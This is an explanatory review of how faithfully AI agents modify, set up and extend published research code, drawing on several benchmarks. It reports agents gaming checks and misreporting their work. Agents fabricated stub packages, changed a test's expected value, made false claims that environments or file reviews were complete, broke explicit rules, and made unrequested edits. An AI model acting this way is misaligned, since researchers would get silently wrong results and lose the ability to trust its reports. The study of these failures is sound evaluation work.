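# Faithfulness of AI agents that modify existing research code

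## What makes a change to research code faithful?

Machine learning researchers often publish the code behind a paper, and other researchers build on it by rerunning the experiment, swapping in another dataset, or adding a component and measuring its effect. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. An agent is a language model that works over many steps, reading files, editing code and, where its operators allow it, running commands. It does this through a harness, the software that supplies its tools. An agent may return an experiment that runs and prints a believable number but is not the experiment the researcher requested.

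Harnesses differ in how much they let a model do. Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two open-source harnesses in *RExBench*, a benchmark in which agents extend the code of 12 published papers. In OpenHands, a model could search the repository, run shell commands and see the output before its next step. In aider, it received the list of files, chose which to edit and wrote the edits in two turns. The researchers disabled Python execution in both, so no agent could run its own modified experiment.

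### What a research repository contains

A repository contains a project's files and the history of their changes. Data-loading code reads the raw examples, cleans them and splits them into a training set and a test set. Model code defines the network. Training code feeds the model batches of examples and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Evaluation code runs the trained model on the test set and computes the score reported in the paper. Configuration files hold settings such as the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment), so researchers can change an experiment without editing the code. A README file explains how to install and run everything. It is often the main guide, because machine learning repositories typically lack complete documentation, according to *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility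 in Machine Learning Research* (2025).

These parts depend on one another in ways that no single file shows. For example, *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) advises contributors to a public collection of TensorFlow models to predefine every setting, so that a default applies whenever a configuration file omits one. This keeps the files short, but a forgotten setting causes no error, and the experiment runs with the default.

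An agent that modifies an existing research repository produces a patch, the set of line changes that turns the old code into the new. The existing code is called the scaffold. No paper lists every choice its authors made, so an agent that writes an experiment from the paper alone has to make the missing choices itself, and it has nothing to run until it has made most of them. A scaffold already includes those choices, and someone can run it unmodified to get a baseline result to compare with the modified version's. The main difficulty is then finding where the change belongs and what else depends on it.

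Some cases fall in between. For example, *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes a function from a working repository and has the agent rewrite it from the paper's description. Scaffolds are also common enough for the question to matter. Of the 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 that *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified, 33% released code, data and trained weights, 44% released code but no weights, and 13% released no code.

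### The duty to change and the duty to preserve

A faithful patch does what was requested and changes nothing else. A patch can meet either of these requirements while failing the other.

Software engineers already test both whether a change fixes the reported problem and whether everything that worked before still works. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training agents to repair software, uses target tests for the first and regression tests for the second. Requiring both sets a harder standard. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of twenty requests drawn from real repository histories. They completed about half of the chains, but fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

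Research code often has no regression tests, and agents are not good at writing them. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote a test with three checks for a function that processes incoming mail. All three still passed after the benchmark's builders replaced the function's whole body with a line that returns zero. Agents in the benchmark generally tested what a function should do and rarely tested what should stay unchanged.

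Over-editing, or changing code that the request did not cover, is the most common way to fail the duty to preserve. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in short functions so that they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. To fix a bug that needed one changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Some of those additions might be welcome in ordinary software, but in an experiment, masking missing values can change which examples enter an average. When the researchers added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit (the share of the code changed beyond the minimal repair) fell by only a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Research benchmarks such as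 RExBench give agents similar instructions.

### A constructed example

In a fictitious example, a repository contains code that trains a text classifier to sort customer messages into urgent and routine. Of the 10,000 training messages, 9,000 are routine. The test set has 500 messages of each kind. The unmodified code reaches 80.0% accuracy, classifying 490 of the routine test messages correctly but only 310 of the urgent ones, because few of the training messages are urgent. A researcher asks an agent to replace the loss with a class-weighted one and change nothing else.

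The original loss is the average of −log *p* over the training messages, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to a message's correct class. The weighted version multiplies each term by *w* = *N* / (*K* × *n*), where *N* is the number of training messages, *K* the number of classes and *n* the number of training messages in that message's class. An urgent message gets a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 5, and a routine one gets 10,000 / (2 × 9,000), or about 0.56. The same mistake therefore adds nine times as much to the loss on an urgent message as on a routine one. When the weighting is implemented correctly, the model gets 450 routine and 370 urgent messages right, an accuracy of 82.0%.

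| What the patch does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline run) | 80.0% |
| Weighted loss and nothing else | 82.0% |
| Weighted loss written, old loss still in use | 80.0% |
| Weighted loss, plus a doubled batch size | 81.2% |
| Weighted loss, plus removal of duplicate test messages | 80.0% |

The change can be missing from the experiment if the agent writes a correct weighted loss in a new function and adds an option for it to the configuration file, but leaves the training script calling the old loss. This is a no-effect edit, which changes the code without altering what the experiment computes. Fallback code, which substitutes a default or an older result when a step fails so that the run continues, can produce the same 80.0%. For example, the agent's code for counting the classes might hit an error, and an error handler might then set both weights to 1. In both cases, a researcher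 who looks only at the accuracy will conclude that class weighting does not help.

The doubled batch size is an extra change, which the agent may have made to speed up training. The weighted loss works, but because of the extra change the researcher credits it with a gain of 1.2 points when the true gain is 2.0. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that a parameter's name is not enough to tell whether it is part of the experiment or just engineering. Batch size can alter the course of optimisation, the statistics used for normalisation and the effective learning-rate schedule, yet it is edited in the same files as harmless settings such as folder paths. They want researchers to declare in advance which edits a study permits. In the example, the words "change nothing else" do this.

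The duplicates are a flaw the agent inherits. Suppose 100 of the test messages also appear in the training set. They are easy because the model has seen them before, so the scaffold gets 98 right and the version with the weighted loss gets all 100. An agent that keeps strictly to the request leaves them in and reports 82.0%, which is the correct result of the requested experiment but overstates how well the classifier handles new messages. If the agent instead removes the duplicates without mentioning it, its score becomes 720 out of 900, or 80.0%. The scaffold also scores 80.0% with the duplicates included, so the weighted loss seems to have achieved nothing. The fair comparison would be with the scaffold without duplicates, at 702 out of 900, or 78.0%, but nobody ran it.

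### Faithful to what?

The duplicates show that doing what the researcher requested does not fully define faithfulness. An agent can be faithful to the request, to the paper, or to the behaviour of the existing code, and these can conflict.

A paper may report removing duplicates when its code keeps them. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases of such conflicts between paper and code. A request can also depart from the paper on purpose. One RExBench task is to retrain a published model without early stopping, the practice of ending training once the score on held-out data stops improving.

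Conflicts between the request and the code are less obvious, because much of the code reflects habit. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these conflicts in *Precedent or Intent?*, using a small web application, so the findings may not carry over fully to experiments. They gave four agents six choices in which either option passed the tests, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string. With no examples in the repository, all four agents favoured the same option for each choice. When every existing file used the opposite option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. The task description in those trials asked for the existing conventions, so the agents were partly following instructions.

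In a harder test, the researchers wanted an option that no file in the repository used. A code snippet showing the option produced working code that used it in 38 of 60 trials, compared with 59 of 60 for a written rule that the option took precedence over the existing code. A researcher who wants a weighted loss may therefore get better results by writing that it overrides the training script's current loss than by pasting its code into the request.

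Requests leave many decisions unstated. *SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which agents set up and run little-known research repositories. The experts who wrote its model answers had to report every decision the task had left open, such as which token separates two pieces of text. The benchmark's builders then added those decisions to the task descriptions so that two agents that did the job correctly would get the same number. Ordinary requests come with no such list, so the scaffold's defaults determine these decisions.

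When a request ends with "change nothing else", the order of precedence seems fairly clear. The agent should follow the request for whatever it names and otherwise preserve the scaffold's behaviour, including its flaws. It should use the paper to interpret terms the request borrows from it, such as which weighting formula "class-weighted" means. An agent that notices a conflict should keep to that order and mention the conflict. If the researcher instead wants to replicate the paper, the paper comes first, and the agent should fix the scaffold where it departs from the paper.

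Therefore, nobody can judge faithfulness from the output alone. Waks and Glocker illustrate this with two studies whose files are identical and lack the same item. The approved plan required the item in one study but made it optional in the other. Only the first study broke its plan, but nobody could tell this from the files.

### Crashes, correct results and deviations

A modified experiment can crash, finish with the correct result, or finish after departing from the request. A departure that causes no crash and that the agent does not report is a silent deviation. If the agent does report it, for example by writing in its closing message that computing the class counts failed and that it used equal weights, the experiment is still wrong, but the researcher knows this and can fix it.

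Benchmarks mostly measure execution success and final success, which differ slightly from faithfulness. Execution success is the share of runs in which the modified code finishes without an error. Final success is the share whose result matches the reference solution, which is an expert's implementation of the request. Where results vary from run to run, Edwards and colleagues run the reference solution five times with different random seeds and accept any result within two standard deviations of the mean. If runs with the correct weighted loss averaged 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the accepted range would be 81.4% to 82.6%. The run with the doubled batch size, at 81.2%, would fail. A milder unrequested change that scored 81.7% would pass, although the researchers saw no such false positives in their evaluation.

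They call a crash an explicit error, and a run that finishes but misses the expected result an implicit error. Implicit errors overlap with silent deviations but are not the same. The agent that reported using equal weights made an implicit error, but not a silent deviation, because it disclosed the change.

The best figures on how often agents admit to incomplete work come from a related task, file review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files and used the logs to check which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. The rates may differ for research code, where the work involves running experiments.

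*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task that called for a measure of prediction error. An agent running GLM-5.2 instead delivered a ranking that followed from weights it had set by hand. The agent's report listed five limitations, but not the switch to a different question.

Agents' reports also seem to be least reliable when agents depart from their plans, which is when accurate reports matter most. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares plans, action logs and final reports across 2,327 agent sessions. Reports matched what agents had done when they stuck to their plans, but the further agents strayed, the more their reports resembled the abandoned plan.

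### Does a scaffold help or hide?

Existing code probably makes silent deviations rarer, because it already fixes the data split, the text processing, the training schedule and the metric. In the example, the agent has to get only one function and one call right, while an agent working from the paper alone would have to get everything right. Yan and colleagues removed functions instead of whole projects partly because they expected reproduction from scratch to produce discrepancies from human-written code. All four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did worst on papers without released code. However, the comparison was between different papers, and the score counted reproduced results, not silent deviations.

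The opposite argument is that an agent's mistakes are harder to notice in a scaffold, because the scaffold already works before the agent changes it. An agent that writes a classifier from scratch and gets the loss wrong will probably see an error message or a score near 50%, which is chance. The same mistake inside the scaffold can yield 80.0%, which looks plausible. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that wrote plausible code and an agent that reproduced a paper's number can leave behind the same repository, and only evidence from the run can distinguish them. Of the systems it covers, 83% release code, but 38% release random seeds and execution traces.

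A scaffold can make an agent deviate from the request less often and still increase silent deviations, which neither crash the run nor appear in the agent's report. If *d* is the share of runs that deviate and *h* is the share of those deviations that are silent, then silent deviations occur in *d* × *h* of all runs. A scaffold plausibly lowers *d* and raises *h*. In a made-up example, if a scaffold halves *d* from 0.6 to 0.3 but raises *h* from 0.3 to 0.8, the share of runs with silent deviations rises from 0.18 to 0.24, which leaves the researcher worse off.

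## Can agents get an unfamiliar repository running without altering the experiment?

Before an agent can extend a published experiment, it has to get the experiment running, which often requires editing the code. The code may depend on a library version that no longer installs, require a GPU that the machine lacks, or download a dataset from a dead link. Some fixes for these problems change the experiment, and these changes are easy to miss because they affect the baseline run and the modified run alike. If an agent simplifies the message classifier's text processing to get the code running, the comparison between the old loss and the weighted one is still fair, but it concerns a different classifier.

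### What SUPER tested

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built *SUPER* in 2024 to measure this step. The benchmark has 45 hand-written tasks that experts solved from start to finish, 152 sub-problems taken from those solutions, and 604 tasks that GPT-4o generated from README files. In one expert task, the agent has to train a model with a new optimiser and evaluate it on a custom dataset. The researchers chose obscure repositories because these tend to have poor documentation. The median repository had 14 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) in the hand-written tasks and 23 in the generated ones, compared with 12,557 in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of software repair.

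Each expert task needed a single right answer, so the builders added the experts' choices to the task descriptions. They also told the experts to use the repository's defaults wherever possible. They reran each solution, kept it only if the results agreed to within 0.01, and allowed agents the same margin.

The experts had instructions to change the repository as little as possible. If the code expected a CSV file and the data came as JSON, for example, they were to convert the file and leave the code alone. But the scoring covered only the requested values, so an agent could make any change that kept those values within the margin. Some tasks also use only the first ten examples of a dataset to save computing time. Accuracy on ten examples can take only eleven values, so a small alteration might not change it.

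### Runs that got far and runs that got the right answer

The builders scored accuracy, the share of requested values that the agent got right, and landmarks. A landmark is a line of output showing that the run got past a certain step, such as a message that training has finished. The builders picked two to six landmarks from each expert solution and counted how many appeared in the agent's output. A run with the wrong hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) still produces its landmarks, because a training script prints the same closing message whether the learning rate was right or ten times too high.

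The most accurate agent in 2024 was GPT-4o in SWE-agent, a harness designed for fixing software bugs. On the expert tasks, it reached 36.8% of the landmarks but got only 16.3% of the answers right. On the sub-problems, where the benchmark had already run the other steps the agent needed, it reached 74.9% of the landmarks and got 46.1% of the answers right. These gaps overstate how often a run finished with a wrong result, because an agent that hit the 30-minute time limit or the token limit before submitting an answer scored zero for accuracy but still got credit for the landmarks it had reached.

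The generated tasks had no expert solutions, so the builders checked only whether the requested script ran for at least ten seconds without an error. On the sub-problems, where they knew the right answers, this check agreed with the landmarks in 90% of cases but with accuracy in only 69%. Some of the errors counted against the agent. For example, a script could compute the right answer but fail the check because it crashed while drawing a figure. However, the same agent reached 72.5% of the landmarks on these problems and only 41.6% accuracy, so most of the disagreements with accuracy were probably scripts that ran without leading to the right answer. A researcher who trusts any run that finishes is relying on much the same check.

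### Where error messages helped

The builders also sorted the sub-problems by type.

| Sub-problem | Share of sub-problems | Average lines in the expert solution | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (load a custom dataset, keep the first ten examples) | 23.7% | 22.7 | 27% |
| Configuration (set hyperparameters and experiment details) | 12.5% | 8.2 | 38% |
| Goal (run the evaluation and report the metrics) | 25.0% | 6.5 | 43% |
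| Dependencies (install compatible library versions) | 19.7% | 4.1 | 54% |
| Issues (fix errors such as mismatched tensor shapes) | 9.2% | 5.8 | 61% |
| CPU (run GPU code on an ordinary processor) | 7.2% | 5.1 | 73% |

Agents did better where they had an error message to work from. Code that calls a missing GPU stops with an error, and the agent can try fixes until the error goes away. No message appears when an agent loads the wrong ten examples or leaves a hyperparameter at its default. Solution length explains part of the pattern, since data problems needed by far the most code. But the agent solved 43% of goal problems and 61% of issues, although their solutions were similar in length. The results for the smaller categories are noisy, with about 11 sub-problems for CPU and 14 for issues.

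This pattern is bad for faithfulness because the agents were weakest on the data and the configuration, which define the experiment. Mistakes there are the most likely to change the result without stopping the run, whereas dependencies, runtime errors and CPU support mostly determine whether the experiment runs at all.

Agents often did not read the relevant code, and some made up details about it. For example, they added the argument "n_examples=10" to a command when the script had no such argument. Many scripts reject unknown arguments with an error, but some ignore them, and the run then uses the whole dataset. Other agents overlooked an existing argument and tried unsuccessfully to make the same change by editing files.

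Agents did not reconsider their chosen approach until it failed, so they did not revisit one that ran but gave a wrong number. Letting an agent reflect on a failed attempt and start over raised accuracy on the sub-problems only from 41.6% to 45.4%. Reflection began only when an attempt ended without any answer, so a wrong answer never triggered it.

### Newer agents and GPU environments

Scores on the expert tasks have risen since 2024. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) included them in a larger suite of scientific tasks. GPT-5 scored 41% in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, while GPT-5-mini scored 37% and every other agent scored below 25%. GPT-4o had scored 12.2% in the same loop in the original study. Scores also depended on the harness, since replacing an older model with GPT-5 in another harness, Smolagents Coder, lowered the score.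 All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so 41% almost certainly understates what agents can do now.

SUPER's expert tasks run without a GPU in about ten minutes, which much of today's research code cannot do. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 repositories created since the start of 2024, nearly all of which support GPUs. Each agent started in a container (an isolated software environment) with two GPUs and their drivers but no deep learning libraries. It could install packages and add helper files but not edit the repository's own source files. Agents therefore could not rewrite an experiment to get it running, but they still chose which library versions to install.

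Hidden checks then tested each environment in stages. The first runtime check ran the model's training or inference code on a CPU. Others tested whether the deep learning framework could access the GPU, whether it could compute on one GPU, and whether training could run across several. At each stage, the researchers left out repositories that did not support it. They also compared each agent's report with the results and counted its false claims.

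| Agent | Runs on CPU | Framework can access GPU | Computes on one GPU | Runs across several GPUs | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 58.6% | 79.5% | 44.2% | 34.4% | 4 |
| Claude Code (GLM-4.7) | 55.2% | 90.9% | 48.8% | 37.5% | 18 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 51.7% | 93.2% | 41.9% | 37.5% | 20 |
| NexAU (DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1) | 55.2% | 93.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% | 16 |

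Most environments looked ready and then failed on the repository's real code. In a Meta repository called sapiens, two agents installed the computer vision library mmcv, which imported without trouble, but neither built the compiled part that the training code needed. Both spent more than ten minutes and created environments of over 11 gigabytes without fixing this. More effort did not generally help either, since NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens as Codex and did equally well on the last stage.

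In nearly all of the 58 false claims, the agent reported that something worked when it did not. Agents tended to infer this from clean installation logs without running the code. Codex made far fewer such claims, partly because it often left uncertain fields blank. Three of the false claims gave a wrong library version or a path that did not exist. A wrong version could later leave a researcher unable to explain a changed result.

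Wang and colleagues tested whether code ran but did not compare its output with the published results. An environment could pass every stage and still produce different numbers because of its library versions. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this on 51 tasks from machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. A hidden pipeline runs an experiment from the paper in the agent's environment and checks the outputs. The main cause of failure there was stopping too early, which accounted for 102 of the 181 recorded failures according to Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*. The agents had run some checks, but these did not cover the task.

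### When a required package does not exist

The next person to run the code usually discovers a false claim that an environment works, because the code crashes. In Matter's own experiments, agents got the code to run by inventing the missing part.

Matter ran agents in two published set-up harnesses, Repo2Run and SetupX, on repositories that each needed a package no agent could legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement or changed the tests, so any passing run counted as fabrication. The agents typically tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stub, a stand-in that lets the tests run without the original functionality. Both harnesses mostly recorded these runs as successes.

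Telling the agents not to fabricate the package helped only somewhat. Without a rule against it, agents in SetupX fabricated the package in all 16 runs. When the prompt forbade replacements and asked for a failure report instead, they still did so in 15 of 24 runs. Some agents cited the rule shortly before breaking it, and one described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

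Matter also altered four real repositories. In three, the missing component was publicly available, and SetupX restored it correctly. In the fourth, the tests needed a secret key that was nowhere in the repository. The agent made up a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

In a research repository, the stand-in might be a home-made tokeniser (the component that splits text into pieces) or a rewritten metric. The experiment would then produce believable numbers for something other than the published method. Agents mostly fabricated when no legitimate fix existed, so the risk depends on how often research code lacks something that nobody can obtain. This seems fairly common. *SUPER* reports that 19 of 100 inspected tasks from its generated set were not feasible, most often because code was missing or dataset links were dead or restricted.

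The study also tested remedies on Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna in a simpler harness. Both models fabricated in all 16 baseline runs. A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, because neither model used it. Combining the tool with a general policy against gaming tests reduced fabrication to 5 of 16 runs for Luna but did not reduce it for Qwen. Adding a rule that specifically prohibited replacement packages reduced it to 0 runs for Luna and 2 for Qwen. Neither model fabricated when the rule was in the system prompt and submitting a report ended the run.

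The same remedy did not transfer easily to Repo2Run, where all 16 runs still passed the tests after Matter added the text to the existing prompt. The number fell to zero only once the agent could report a problem through the same kind of tool call as its other actions, and a new prompt replaced one that stressed passing the tests and repeated this at every step. A researcher who asks an agent to "get the tests passing" may therefore be encouraging fabrication, although the experiment changed the prompt and the reminders together, so it is unclear which mattered.

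The samples are small, with two invented situations in the later experiments and 16 runs per condition. The method counted a run as fabricated even if the agent admitted to the stub in its closing message, so the figures measure how often agents replaced a missing package. The share of runs in which they did so without disclosing it may be lower.

### Repairs that run and return something else

Sometimes every package is available but the old code no longer works with the current versions. The agent can then install the old versions or update the code. In *SUPER*, a typical expert fix was to install an older version of the transformers library, which generally keeps the original behaviour. Updating the code is riskier, because a newer version of a function may run without an error but return a different result.

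In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk using 73 small tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite, mostly changes between Python 3.9 and 3.12. None of the tasks is research code, but the same changes affect experiments written in Python. For example, Python's `sum()` now returns a more precise result, which no longer matches totals stored earlier. In an experiment, this would usually change only the last digits of a metric.

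A change to random.seed, the Python function that makes a script's random numbers repeatable, could matter more. Newer versions of Python accept fewer types of seed, so an old script that uses a pair of numbers as its seed would fail. An agent could stop the error by converting the pair to text, but the script would then draw different random numbers, which could change the order of the training examples or the split between training and test data.

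In the part of the study closest to ordinary agent work, models wrote complete repaired programs for 52 of the tasks. They saw the old program, excerpts from the release notes, the requirement, and one typical input with its correct output. Each model wrote four programs per task, and the researchers judged every program on hidden inputs. They also counted how many of the wrong programs passed a check on the typical input, and how many still passed after they added one edge input, written from the release note to test the change.

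| Model | Programs that ran cleanly | Wrong programs among them | Wrong programs passing the typical check | Still passing with the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 137 | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 174 | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 199 | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The percentages are averages across the documented changes. For all three models, more than half of the wrong programs that ran cleanly would have passed the ordinary check. A set-up repair can therefore run and give the right output on a familiar example while changing what the code does on other inputs. Testing one well-chosen input caught most of these errors for the two weaker models and rejected no correct program. The expected output came from running the old program under the old version, so this test works only when someone can still run the original code.

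GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but they were the hardest to catch. With the edge input in place, 5.8% of its attempts were wrong programs that passed the check, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 4.3% for qwen3.6. A more capable model, like a scaffold, could therefore reduce deviations overall but leave more silent ones. The evidence is thin, because GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs came from only nine documented changes, and gpt-oss-20b's figure is low partly because 62 of its 208 responses were not valid programs.

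The models' own tests were a poor substitute for the edge input. Each model had to supply test inputs and the outputs it expected. gpt-oss-20b's tests rejected 61 of 94 correct programs because the model had predicted the wrong output. GPT-5.6-luna's tests were more accurate, rejecting 23 of 176 correct programs, but 15 of its wrong programs passed both its own tests and the typical check. The edge input caught only four of those 15.

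Chen and colleagues also gave models a fixed menu of code fragments, which let the researchers test every possible repair. The typical check accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs, and adding the edge input reduced this to 6.5%. With a larger menu, the rates were 27.8% and 4.5%. The risk thus depends on which wrong repairs are available, but adding the edge input removed most of it in both cases.

People can disagree about whether a repair is wrong. Three human reviewers examined 40 of the tasks for hidden checks that were stricter than the stated requirement, and a majority found this problem in only one, the task about random.seed. The same disagreement could arise over an experiment. A different shuffle of the training data is acceptable to a researcher testing whether class weighting helps, but not to one trying to reproduce a published number exactly.

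## Can agents fill in a missing function so that it matches the paper?

A code change is easiest to grade when the correct answer already exists. LMR-Bench and similar benchmarks therefore use masking, which means removing a function from a published repository and using the original as the reference solution. In the message-classifier example, the masked function might be the weighted loss. The call to it would already be in place, so the agent would only have to get the formula right.

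### How LMR-Bench built its tasks

LMR-Bench contains 28 of these tasks from 23 papers on language processing. To build it, Yan and colleagues had 12 researchers choose papers from the previous five years whose official code still worked. The researchers reran each repository in its own container. They picked an algorithm from the paper, found the code that implemented it, and moved that code into a separate function if necessary. They described the function's purpose, inputs and outputs, the other files it depended on, and any extra steps such as calls to outside libraries. Finally, they deleted the function's body and kept a copy for grading.

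The two largest of the benchmark's nine categories are training objectives and evaluation metrics. A mistake in either can easily change an experiment's results without stopping the run.

Each task has about three unit tests. Each test runs the function on a recorded input and compares its output with the original function's. Most outputs are numbers, but when the output is text, the test accepts anything similar enough to the original. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

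A language model also graded each new function, reading it alongside the instruction and the original function and putting it into one of three categories. "Logically incorrect" means the algorithm is wrong. "Logically correct but incorrectly implemented" means the design is sound but the code has bugs or mishandles unusual inputs. The third category is "completely correct". Human experts sorted the same functions into the same categories, spending about ten minutes on each function.

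### Why agents did worse than prompted models

Yan and colleagues tested three models in two set-ups. In the first, the model got the text of the paper, the file with the missing function, the instruction and related code from other files, and wrote the function in a single reply. In the second, the model worked as an agent in OpenHands. It got a folder with the paper's PDF and the repository, plus an instruction naming the function, and could choose its own approach.

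| Model and set-up | Passed all unit tests | Completely correct (model judge) | Completely correct (humans) | Logically incorrect (model judge) | Logically incorrect (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 53.6% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 60.7% |
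| GPT-4.1, agent | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% |
| o4-mini, agent | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 39.3% |

All three models passed fewer unit tests as agents, even though they had the whole repository. The gaps are small, at four, three and two tasks, with each task worth 3.6 points.

This is probably because the agents had to do work that the benchmark had already done for the prompted models. They had to extract the paper's text from the PDF, which often garbled formulas and pseudocode, and find the relevant code in other files. In one run, the model provider's safety filter apparently rejected a prompt from OpenHands, and the function stayed empty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether access to a full repository helps or hurts.

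Agents did better than a fixed procedure in a benchmark that let them test their work. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) masked functions in the code of four papers and gave each agent the command that runs the experiment. The agent had to write the function, run the experiment and report its results. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks as an agent, compared with 8.3% when it followed a fixed procedure of finding the relevant text and code, writing the function and running it once. o3-mini passed 33.3% as an agent and 27.8% with the fixed procedure.

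Much of the benefit probably came from debugging. The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. Agents fixed the crash and got the code to run in 29.1% of runs, but the code was correct in only 18.6%. So in about one run in ten, debugging seems to have replaced a crash with a wrong result.

### Where the graders disagreed

LMR-Bench's three grading methods often gave different results for the same function. GPT-4.1's prompted answers passed the unit tests on 12 of the 28 tasks. Human graders rated nine of its functions completely correct, while the model judge rated only two that way. The judge therefore found fault with at least ten functions that passed every test.

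Whether agents look worse than prompted models also depends on the grader. The judge counted more completely correct functions when GPT-4.1 and o4-mini worked as agents than when they were prompted, but the human count showed this only for o4-mini, by one task.

Yan and colleagues mostly blame the judge, which tended to penalise functions that differed from the original even when they were correct. The judge and the humans agreed on 62.5% of functions and contradicted each other on 9.5%. In all but one of the contradictions, the humans accepted a function that the judge had rejected. The exception involved code that failed to run. The humans also made mistakes, often giving unfamiliar but plausible solutions credit for correct logic even when the output was wrong.

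Unit tests accept any code that gives the right output, but they only cover the recorded inputs. One task asks for the loss function of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For each pair, let *m* measure how much more the model favours the preferred answer than an unchanged reference model does. The loss is −log σ(β*m*), where σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting, typically between 0.1 and 0.5.

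The o4-mini agent divided by β instead of multiplying. Its version runs without an error, but with β = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5 it gives a loss of 0.007 instead of 0.668. The agent would pass a test that set β to 1, because the two formulas would then agree. The mistake may have arisen because the function's description calls β a "temperature", and code usually divides by a temperature.

The model judge is given the original code, so it can detect a wrong formula without depending on particular test inputs. It can also detect a missing branch. Another task has a switch between two versions of a loss, and GPT-4o's function ignored it. A function that ignored the switch but implemented the default version correctly would pass every test that used the default. However, the judge doesn't run the code.

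The tests use outputs from the original code, and the judge's prompt includes that code but not the paper, so neither directly measures fidelity to the paper. If the original code departs from the paper, a function that follows the paper can fail both. Only human graders could catch this, and only if they check the paper.

### What the agents got wrong

The three agents failed the unit tests on 58 tasks between them. The error shares that Yan and colleagues report fit this total.

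| Cause | Share | Failures out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete comprehension of the problem | 43.1% | 25 |
| Brittle code, such as syntax errors or unhandled edge cases | 27.6% | 16 |
| Failure to find or use code in other files | 13.8% | 8 |
| Garbled papers and rejected prompts | 15.5% | 9 |

The DPO error falls under comprehension. The cross-file problem occurred, for example, with SimPO, a related loss that requires the model to favour the preferred answer by a set margin. The repository stores the settings for this margin outside the function, but the agent did not use them and hard-coded a margin of 1.0, with the comment "This can be a hyperparameter". It also left out β and averaged the scores over the whole batch before computing the loss. These errors need not cause a crash, and a researcher who then tried several margins in the configuration file would be running the same experiment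 each time.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a repository's layout predicts success. In a logistic regression, each additional unit of folder depth was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of success (coefficient 0.80, *p* = 0.001), and each additional unit of subfolders per folder with roughly half the odds (−0.68, *p* = 0.003). The length of the file containing the function and the choice of model had no clear effect.

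This is weak evidence. The paper gives no sample size for the regression, but the tasks come from only 23 papers, so there are about 23 layouts to compare. Runs on the same repository are not independent, which makes the *p*-values look stronger than they are. Layout could also be a proxy for another factor, such as how carefully the developers organised the code.

### Details that papers leave out

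An agent may understand a paper and still write a function that fails the tests, because papers omit details. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 functions from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024, with ten test cases per function. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 39% of the functions.

Researchers listed everything that the papers left out or described differently from the code, and gave the list to three models. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini gained only five points and o3-mini four. Typical omissions were batch sizes, safeguards against division by zero, rules for splitting data and criteria for stopping training early. Mismatches between paper and code were much rarer. Some failures on these benchmarks are therefore reasonable guesses that differ from the original researchers' choices.

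Xiang and colleagues also measured how much the repository helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7% of tasks with only the algorithm's description and the function's signature, which names its inputs and outputs. It solved 5% when it could also search the paper and its references. When it could instead search the repository and the web and test its code, it solved 32%. With all of these tools, it solved 39%.

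The averages over all the models they tested are more worrying for anyone concerned about silent deviations.

| Average over all models | No tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|
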